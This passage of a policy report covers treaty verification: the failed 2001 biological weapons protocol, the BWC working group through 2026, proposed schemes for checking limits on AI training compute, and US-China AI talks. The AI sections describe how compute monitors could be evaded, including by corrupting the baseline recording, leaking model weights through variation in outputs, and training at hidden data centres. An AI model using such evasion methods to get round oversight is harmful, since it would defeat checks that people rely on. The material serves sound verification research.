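The American government's other concern was that inspectors of its defence programme might learn which germs American vaccines could not stop. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy. The government said both projects were defensive, but it had apparently not mentioned them in its annual declarations. The factory was awkward for both supporters and opponents of inspection,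 because it made the United States look as if it had something to hide but also suggested that a country could build such a plant unnoticed.

### How good the American reasons were

Supporters of the protocol replied that the United States had judged it by the wrong standard. They argued that random visits would make it riskier to use a declared factory as cover, though they did not expect the visits to uncover a secret weapons plant. A challenge investigation based on intelligence could go straight to the suspicious site, which removes d and v from the calculation. Supporters also said the United States was comparing the protocol with perfect verification, when the alternative was no verification.

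Tóth's text would have given the host about two weeks' notice of a random visit and let it decide how much the visitors saw. A challenge investigation of a site would have needed majority approval from the new organisation's council, and the debate would have given the host time to clean up.

Critics also pointed out that American demands had helped weaken the draft protocol. The drug industry had lobbied hard against random visits, and the United States had resisted rules that would have exposed more of its defence work. Each concession limited the secrets inspectors might learn, but also made them less likely to catch a violation. The United States could then fairly complain that the protocol was too weak to justify the secrets it would still expose. There may have been no level of inspection that could catch violations without exposing too many secrets.

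Britain held practice inspections at drug companies and government laboratories in the 1990s, and countries including Australia, Brazil and Canada took part in similar trials. Inspectors and hosts generally reported that companies could protect their secrets while still giving visitors a reasonable idea of what a site did. These results weaken the American argument that inspections would expose company secrets. They are much weaker evidence that inspections would detect violations, because the hosts were volunteers with nothing to hide. American critics of the text, including the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, wanted trials with larger teams and longer visits before anyone settled the rules.

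Other countries shared responsibility for the failure with the United States. Revill and colleagues note that other major powers had some of the same concerns, and that most Western governments had replaced the word "verification" with talk of "enhancing confidence". In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and four other countries had asked to return to the old draft with its thousand brackets. Tóth's text might therefore have failed even if Washington had accepted it. But the American refusal ended the talks. That December the United States proposed closing the Ad Hoc Group for good, which angered other members so much that they suspended the review conference for a year.

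### What chemical companies accepted

The American objections are less convincing because the chemical industry has agreed to this kind of inspection. Governments completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. Under the convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial chemical plants all over the world. Before the pandemic, it was visiting about 240 of them a year.

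| | Draft biological protocol, 2001 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors look for** | Signs that work has no peaceful purpose | Listed chemicals, undeclared production and missing quantities |
| **Notice of a routine visit to a company** | About two weeks | Usually two to five days |
| **Inspection on suspicion** | Needs a majority of the council to approve | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it |

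Chemical companies accepted these visits because managed access protected them. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove private papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it keeps them out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question in another way. Inspectors also carry an instrument that identifies the chemicals in a sample. Its software can run in a restricted mode that shows only substances relevant to the treaty, so a company's secret ingredient does not appear on the screen.

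A similar filter would be harder to design for biology, because a harmful germ and a useful one may be closely related. Chemical inspectors can also check for missing material, because a nerve agent has known ingredients and a country needs tons of them for a militarily useful stock. A shortage in a plant's records can therefore suggest diversion, as it can with uranium but not with bacteria.

The politics of the chemical and drug industries also differed. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues, thought chemical companies felt some "historical guilt" about their part in making chemical weapons that drug companies did not share. The American chemical industry had also helped shape the rules of the chemical weapons treaty by advising negotiators for years and helping run trial inspections. It had a financial reason to support the treaty too, because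 members must restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the biological protocol failed.

The chemical treaty has its own failures. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent, less than a year after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing.

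### The working group created in 2022

For two decades after 2001, the members of the biological convention met regularly but did not negotiate on inspection. They reopened the subject at the 2022 review conference. Accusations of weapons research prevented the conference from agreeing on its usual review of the treaty, but it still created a working group to strengthen the convention, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The group's mandate covers compliance and verification and allows for "possible legally binding measures" (quoted in UNIDIR, 2026).

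The conference also asked the group to design two new bodies. One would advise members on scientific developments, through a forum open to all of them and a committee of up to 25 experts. The other would help poorer countries get equipment and training for peaceful biology. Article X of the convention promises "the fullest possible exchange" of such things, and many developing countries see this as their reward for giving up the weapons. Diplomats have linked the two proposals so closely that they reorder paragraphs to make the texts match.

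Neither body would inspect anything, but they would be a large addition to a treaty that had a support staff of three in 2022, when the OPCW employed several hundred people. That year, Revill, Borrie and Lennane recommended modest additions of this kind, along with a new expert study of verification technology. They thought these steps suited the politics of the time better than another attempt at a full protocol.

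The group decides by consensus, so any one of 189 members can block a decision. This makes the treaty harder to amend than an agreement between two parties. If each member had only a 1% chance of blocking a decision, independently of the others, the chance that none would is 0.99 to the power of 189, or about 15%. The true odds of agreement are better, because governments influence each other and most small ones go along with a broad agreement.

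In late 2024, many governments wanted to hold a special conference in 2025 to adopt the two bodies early. Russia stopped this almost single-handedly by interpreting the group's mandate differently from the plan's supporters, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group then missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025 and closed its December session without a final report.

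### What Iran, Russia and the United States object to

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, either formally or in side meetings. That figure overstates how close they were to success, because it measures the amount of text and the remaining passages include some of the hardest. All of the agreed text is provisional, since members can go back on any paragraph if they do not accept the whole. On the first day of the session, some governments refused to confirm wording their own diplomats had accepted in private. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, adjourned early and told everyone to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

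CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August meeting, their ministers promised to cooperate more closely on the convention. Iran has long argued that sanctions and export controls on biotechnology break the promise in Article X. Exporting countries insist on their right to refuse a sale that might help someone make a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the issue as still deeply contested. Russia wants the annual declarations to cover military laboratories that countries run abroad, a demand aimed mainly at the United States. It also objects to letting donors speak at meetings as observers.

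American objections have become more prominent. In February the United States proposed that future talks on verification cover only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy them. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that many delegations resisted, some because they wanted checks on whether rich countries were sharing technology. In August the United States questioned the words "legally binding" and opposed accepting money from non-members such as the European Union. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists that Chinese and American academics had helped to write. China insisted on at least a sentence acknowledging the guidelines.

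The United States has not rejected verification altogether. In 2025 it invited other countries to join an American-led project to use AI to check compliance with the convention, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Other verification technology has also improved since 2001. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, points to open-source evidence and to *microbial forensics*, which traces a germ to its origin. Researchers in Hamburg are training an AI system to detect when a factory has swapped its usual bacterial strain for another, without revealing the details of the factory's process. If that works, it would do for biology roughly what the restricted software does for chemical samples. Revill cautions that members may not accept every method that is now technically possible.

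The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some delegates were already wondering whether to move part of the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which would avoid the dispute over sharing technology because the Protocol has no clause on it.

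Even full agreement in December would not give the convention any inspectors. The group's report would go to a review conference in 2027, which would set up another working group to discuss verification. The conference after that is not due until 2032.

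## How limits on AI computing power could be checked without exposing research

Diplomats have tried since 1991 to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons. Researchers are already designing inspections for AI, although governments have not agreed on any limits to enforce. Most of their proposals deal with computing power, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than ideas. Under these proposals, a country would show that it was keeping to a limit without revealing its models or methods to a rival.

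### Baker's plan from 2023

In 2023, Baker studied nuclear inspections to find out whether something similar could work for AI. Under Baker's plan, every cutting-edge AI chip would have built-in features to help verify how its owner uses it, such as a log that nobody can alter without leaving signs. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips were there and had not been tampered with, then use the logs to check whether the owner had followed the rules. Baker chose chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are harder to track.

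Baker then looked for nuclear agreements that had overcome problems as serious as the likely objections. Governments would have to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their missile bases were. Inspectors would come close to secret equipment, but nuclear inspectors had stood next to covered centrifuges and warheads. Rough calculations suggested that inspecting chips in large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

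This optimism depended on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check a chip without exposing its owner's data, and governments would have to start with a limited system that they could expand later, as they had with nuclear inspections. The IAEA checked only research reactors before it covered whole nuclear industries, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Neither preparation had got far in 2023, so the plan was untested.

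### Declaring data centres and counting chips

Two years later Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described a fuller scheme, based on published research and 18 interviews with experts. It begins with declarations. Companies and cloud providers would report which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions:

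1. Did the declared work really happen as the owner described it?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other work on the side?
4. Are there data centres that nobody declared?

The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. This spares universities and small companies from inspection but leaves smaller uses of AI unchecked.

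A government that wants to cheat can choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect, so the whole scheme's chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would catch a false report 99% of the time but find a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. The government would build a hidden data centre, and p in the earlier test would be 30%.

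Counting new chips looks like the easiest step, because so few companies can make them. Baker noted that uranium, by comparison, comes from many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. (A GPU is the most common type of AI chip.) Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

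A chip count shows how many chips a country has and where they are, but not what they are used for. Both sides would also have to trust the factories' records, which could be awkward because China would rely on a company in Taiwan and the United States on Chinese chipmakers. Tracking chips from the factory would miss the millions already sold, and most of those would have to be declared.

### Confirming what the chips did

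A count of chips, unlike a count of missiles, does not settle whether anyone has broken the rules, because chips are dual use. Inspectors therefore need to know how much computing a site did and what it was for. Researchers measure computing in *operations*, which are single steps of arithmetic. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to account for each customer's use:

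C = r × u × t × n

C is the total number of operations, r the most a chip can do per second, u the share of that maximum it achieves in practice, t the time in seconds and n the number of chips. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit, can do about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of their maximum for 30 days would do:

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 10,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

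If the owner declares work that adds up to 8 × 10^24 operations, nearly a quarter of the computing would seem to be unaccounted for, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their maximum. But if they ran at 31%, nothing is missing. This uncertainty is much larger than the similar one in uranium accounting, so inspectors need other evidence of what the chips were doing.

| Method | What it can show | What stays secret | What both sides must trust | How far it has got |
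|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Which software and model ran | Weights, data and code, which stay encrypted | The chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale, but probably not secure enough |
| **Taps on the links between chips** | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The traffic, if it stays inside sealed equipment | The taps and the computers that analyse the traffic | Designs |
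| **Sensors and repeated runs** | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for the chips' activity | Weights and code, if the repeat takes place in a sealed cluster | The sensors and the cluster | Small laboratory tests |
| **Fingerprints of everything entering and leaving** | Whether the owner's later account matches the traffic | The traffic itself | That the site has no other connection to the outside | A software simulation |
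| **Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence** | Any violation that enough people know about | Whatever staff are not allowed to disclose | That staff can speak safely | Long used for other purposes |

*Secure boot*, a security feature in chips, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can then keep a record of what the chip does. Another feature, *confidential computing*, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data that neither can read. An inspector could use it to test a company's model for a dangerous ability. The company would know that only a "pass" or "fail" had left the chip, and the inspector would know that the company had not seen the questions in advance. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

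Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions of these chip security features. A government might also distrust a rival's chips, just as Pakistan worried that an American nuclear lock would contain a hidden switch. An American company's security feature will not reassure Beijing much if the company could have built in a backdoor.

Separate devices avoid some of this problem because both sides can examine them before installation. A *network tap* copies the data passing between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared work. Owners could add some taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. Some engineers also want *hardware-enabled guarantees* that would stop a chip from doing prohibited work. These would enforce an agreement as well as check it, but whoever controlled them might be able to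 switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### What sensors can and cannot prove

Inspectors could also check a training run by repeating parts of it. The owner keeps a record of the run, and inspectors choose parts at random and rerun them on a small cluster that both sides guard. If the results match, the record is probably genuine. Inspectors must then make sure that the chips did nothing else. Sensors could help, because a chip draws current in different patterns when it trains a model and when it runs a finished one.

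In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the current supplied to a chip could reveal prohibited training. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded more than 23 hours of current. A program was trained only on permitted work and designed to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

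These results are good, but the experiment used only one chip and a tiny model, and the cheat did not adapt to the detector. If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a single alarm, but inspectors would clearly need a way to combine evidence from many chips before accusing anyone.

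The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If an operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors can test the monitor with work they know to be training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every failure. The inspectors would therefore have to supervise the initial recording closely, which would require more access to the site.

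Power measurements alone also cannot show that the declared work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) makes this point even while assuming that inspectors have a perfect meter, because the operator still controls the settings that determine how much computing the chips do per unit of energy. Inspectors therefore need both repeated runs, which can confirm the declared work, and sensors, which can put an upper limit on how much other work could have taken place alongside it.

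### Recording what goes in and out

Another proposal monitors the data centre's connections to the outside rather than its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which all traffic would pass. For each batch of data, the gateway calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash.

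The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. The inspectors can later demand the data behind any hash. That data goes to a secure facility, where computers check that it matches the hash and that the declared work would have produced it. The owner cannot change the data afterwards to support a different account, because it would no longer match the hashes.

Random checks work here as they did for warheads. If an owner has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record:

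1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

Neither side has to trust a computer that the other built. Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre to give each side its own copy of the signals it needs to check. The owner can see that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can see that the owner has not altered the hashes. Both sides generate the random numbers together, so neither can use them to hide a message.

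The gateway would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, though it would not prevent the work itself. This depends on the building having no other connection, which inspectors would have to monitor the building to confirm. A more serious weakness is that AI models' answers vary slightly, and the variation could carry hidden information. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculated, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a large model in less than three days. Repeating a model's work more exactly would reduce this risk.

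The design exists only on paper and in a simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, compared with 100 billion on a typical data centre link. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. That would be a low-risk experiment for two governments to run together, since neither would have to bring a real model.

### Relying on several methods

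Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle be used alone to answer all four questions, but the researchers do not expect any one to be enough. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%.

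In practice, the layers are less independent than that. A government that frightens its engineers weakens both whistleblower programmes and interviews. A flaw in one company's chips could affect both the features built into them and the computers that analyse the taps. The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

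### Searching for hidden data centres

All these methods, like the early nuclear inspections in Iraq, apply only to sites that inspectors know about. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators of the early nuclear safeguards left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites. An AI agreement would also depend on intelligence agencies to do this.

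Large data centres are hard to disguise as ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a site that has the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips and draws about 10 megawatts. Such a site gives off so much heat that it needs large cooling equipment, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on such a small building stands out. Electricity records can also help, because an earlier study estimated that only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check one by one.

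The figure of 10,000 chips rests mainly on one open study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that a single study cannot establish the smallest site anyone could find, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

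Sales records set a looser limit on how many chips could be at secret sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. But a million chips would be enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each, so sales records cannot yet show that no secret site exists.

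### How long a hidden site would need

The danger from a hidden site depends on how fast it could train a model. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 5 × 10^26 operations, and each chip at a hidden site does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is 40% of an H100's maximum. The time needed is the size of the run divided by the speed of the whole site. For 10,000 chips:

5 × 10^26 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

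That is about four years, while a site with 100,000 chips would need about 145 days. The difference matters because rivals may be only months apart. A four-year secret run would probably be out of date before it finished, but 145 days is shorter than most estimates of the American lead over China.

These times shrink as developers find more efficient ways to train models. If efficiency improves threefold every year, a run that starts a year from now needs only a third as many operations to produce an equally capable model:

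| Start of the run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 1,447 days | 145 days |
| **In one year** | 482 days | 48 days |
| **In two years** | 161 days | 16 days |
| **In three years** | 54 days | 5 days |

After about two years, a smaller site can do what once took a site ten times its size. This assumes that the secret project learns of every improvement in methods, which is plausible for published methods but less so for those that companies keep to themselves. The best open models would also have improved by then, so the hidden model might no longer give its owner an advantage. But if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, a fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker each year, and inspectors have to find ever smaller sites.

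### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

The problem is worst for proposals with low limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. The institute believes that *superintelligence*, AI much more capable than people at every mental task, would probably lead to human extinction if built with today's methods. The treaty would prevent anyone from building it until doing so was safe, which might take decades.

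An executive council led by the United States and China would run the proposed agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and would have to approve and monitor runs above 10^22. The ban would cover runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The other proposals with a fixed limit that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would allow runs of up to 10^25 or 10^27. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips at these sites.

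The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the training limit of 10^24 operations. At the speed used above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach that limit, while a hidden site of 1,000 chips would pass it in about a month and one of 10,000 chips in less than three days. A low training limit leaves a wide margin of safety, which is useful because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. But a low limit can also be broken at sites that satellites may not be able to find. A high limit is easier to enforce but gives less protection.

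Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, cost industry a lot of money and risk exposing secrets, but they argue that the danger justifies these drawbacks. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it. They argue that nobody can pause alone. A pause by the United States might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both the United States and China might last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

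A limit on computing power alone would not achieve the draft agreement's purpose, because better algorithms would keep making small training runs more powerful. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

### Checking what researchers are working on

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such restrictions. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at power stations since 1978. An AI program could review a company's code and report only possible violations. Governments could also interview researchers, examine research plans in advance, and reward whistleblowers. An American programme against financial fraud gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since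 2010.

Small experiments are the main difficulty in checking these limits. Scher cites an earlier study which found that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models had needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting later tests, because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, and researchers need many more chips to find out which ones will succeed.

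Few people have the skills to advance the most capable models. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people might need monitoring, and guesses that a legal ban would reduce their work on prohibited subjects to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That guess rests on little evidence, and the actual reduction would depend on how strictly governments enforce the ban. The guess may also become less relevant as AI systems do more of the research themselves. These systems are easy to copy and hard to find, although monitoring them closely raises fewer privacy objections than monitoring people.

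Limits on research also conflict with keeping research separate. Inspectors who read code and research plans may learn almost everything about a rival's methods, while those who count chips learn little. This holds even if an AI program filters the inspectors' reports, because someone has to check that the program works. S, the harm from exposed secrets in the earlier test, would therefore be very high. A government willing to accept inspectors in its leading laboratories would already have gone much of the way toward merging research.

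### Whether AI is more like missiles or germs

AI resembles nuclear technology in some ways and biology in others.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardest thing to get** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Skill, since germs multiply | Large numbers of chips for training, far fewer for running a copied model |
| **Whether theft leaves a gap in the accounts** | Yes | No | Yes for chips, no for weights |
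| **Signs visible from outside** | Particles, shock waves, large buildings | Few | Heat and power use at large sites, few at small ones |
| **Who does the sensitive work** | Mostly governments | Governments, universities and drug companies | Mostly private companies |

Critics of the nuclear comparison, cited by Hatz, argue that AI is useful throughout the economy, consists largely of software and changes too fast for institutions to keep up. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do. Baker adds that uranium enrichment releases tiny particles that inspectors can detect at a distance, and that nothing similar reveals a computer program.

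These differences affect some kinds of rule more than others. Knowledge about nuclear weapons also spread. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but nuclear inspections still worked fairly well because the weapons material remained hard to make. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord expects ideas about AI to leak even from laboratories guarded as closely as the Manhattan Project. A limit on the largest training runs could still work, as nuclear inspections did, for as long as those runs need tens of thousands of chips.

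The comparison with biology is stronger for copied weights and for anything else that needs few chips. A small experiment on a new algorithm can be run in an ordinary office. Inspectors checking such work would face the difficulty that helped defeat the biological protocol in 2001, when the United States argued that visits would expose secrets without catching cheats.

Publishing a model's weights makes the problem worse. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, and no treaty could recall all the copies. Hatz notes that this has no close nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips, since people who download a finished model do not have to train one. The draft agreement on superintelligence would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, but many changes to a model need far less. An agreement would have to cover the decision to publish, which is made before inspectors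 have anything to count.

Nuclear power is a more helpful precedent than nuclear weapons for dealing with private ownership. Most leading AI models belong to companies, which would bear much of the risk of having their secrets exposed, as Pfizer did in 1994. But the IAEA has long inspected privately owned power stations. When other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, the states with nuclear weapons offered to let inspectors into their commercial plants too. According to Baker, the IAEA says nobody has substantiated a leak of the confidential information it has collected since 1970.

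AI companies have more to lose from a leak, though, because a thief can use a stolen model's weights almost at once, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a centrifuge still has to build it. Private ownership also makes it harder to know whom to blame, because a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. If a government failed to report one it should have noticed, others could suspect it was involved.

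Vaynman and Volpe were pessimistic about AI arms control because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Engineers may be able to make them easier to distinguish. Hatz cites a study by Hickey that draws this lesson from the INF Treaty, under which inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned missile from a permitted one. If chips could run only approved models and not train new ones, inspectors could tell permitted from prohibited computing by looking at the hardware. Nobody has yet shown that such a restriction would hold against a determined government that has the chips.

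Even a good verification system would need constant revision, because the computing needed to match a given AI model may fall by two-thirds every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to ensure that governments understand the newest AI systems and prepare defences before others can build comparable ones. If the defences took too long, governments could gain time by slowing chip production, though this would badly hurt everyone who uses chips.

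## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI, to set up a line for reporting serious incidents and, according to American officials, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed on any limit on AI that inspectors could check. They first agreed to talk in 2023, let the talks lapse after 2024 and resumed them in 2026.

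| When and where | What they agreed | Where the wording comes from | What either side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2023, Woodside** | To hold government talks on AI | Each government's summary of the summit | Whether the talks took place |
| **May 2024, Geneva** | Nothing specific | Separate summaries | Nothing |
| **November 2024, Lima** | People should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's summary of the summit | Nothing |
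| **May 2026, Beijing** | To start a new dialogue on AI | Statements by officials | Whether the talks took place |
| **September 2026, Washington** | The dialogue and an incident channel | Nearly identical texts, which each government published | Whether the channel exists and anyone answers it |
| **November 2026, Shenzhen** | People should be involved in major military decisions | An American official's television interview | Nothing |

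### The talks under Biden

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, reported that both sides said they were satisfied with the exchange but made no concrete decisions and issued no joint statement. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks.

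The two sides wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while China's foreign ministry brought officials from its science, planning, internet and industry agencies. The Americans treated AI as a security risk to manage. The Chinese ministry seemed to see the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as earlier climate talks had. According to the Chinese government, its delegation called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. It also objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, while the Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology.

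At the Geneva talks, American officials wanted to discuss how models might fail, while Chinese diplomats wanted to discuss export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, use Geneva to argue that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts. Those experts would help in discussing model failures, but they can't settle a dispute over chip exports.

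When they met in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one substantive point, that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is complying, because an inspector would have to learn how it orders a nuclear launch, which is among any state's most closely guarded secrets. The promise may hold without checks, because it is hard to see what either leader would gain by handing that decision to a machine. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that the two countries could agree to give up something they want.

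As of May 2026, the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since Lima, according to aisafetychina, a newsletter about Chinese work on AI safety.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important results of the visit.

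Bessent also leads the American side in trade negotiations with China, and the incident channel came out of those talks. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions AI only in its headline and its final sentence, which says that the teams also held dialogues on the subject.

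Xi came to Washington that week, and on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet on the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its two commitments on AI. The governments had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for *super intelligence*, Trump's name for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass people.

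China's State Council published almost the same text the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The Chinese version kept the term "AI", although the White House had announced that the leaders agreed to use the new term. The next exchange is due "in" November in the Chinese version and "by" November in the American one. These differences are trivial, and the commitment is the firmest in the record because both governments published it.

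So far, the two countries have only committed to creating the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to send. The published commitments also set no deadline for a warning and name no office to receive one. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, acknowledged to Al Jazeera that it is unclear whom to call because most governments have no AI department, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

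In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was his expectation, not a joint commitment. The value of such an exchange would depend on which tests he meant, because the methods that reveal the most about dangerous abilities are also the riskiest to share.

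Since then, neither government appears to have published rules for the channel or an account of a formal session of the dialogue. The Korea Times interpreted the promised November exchange as the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the first session may have lasted only a few minutes, because the summit also had to cover trade.

### The understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

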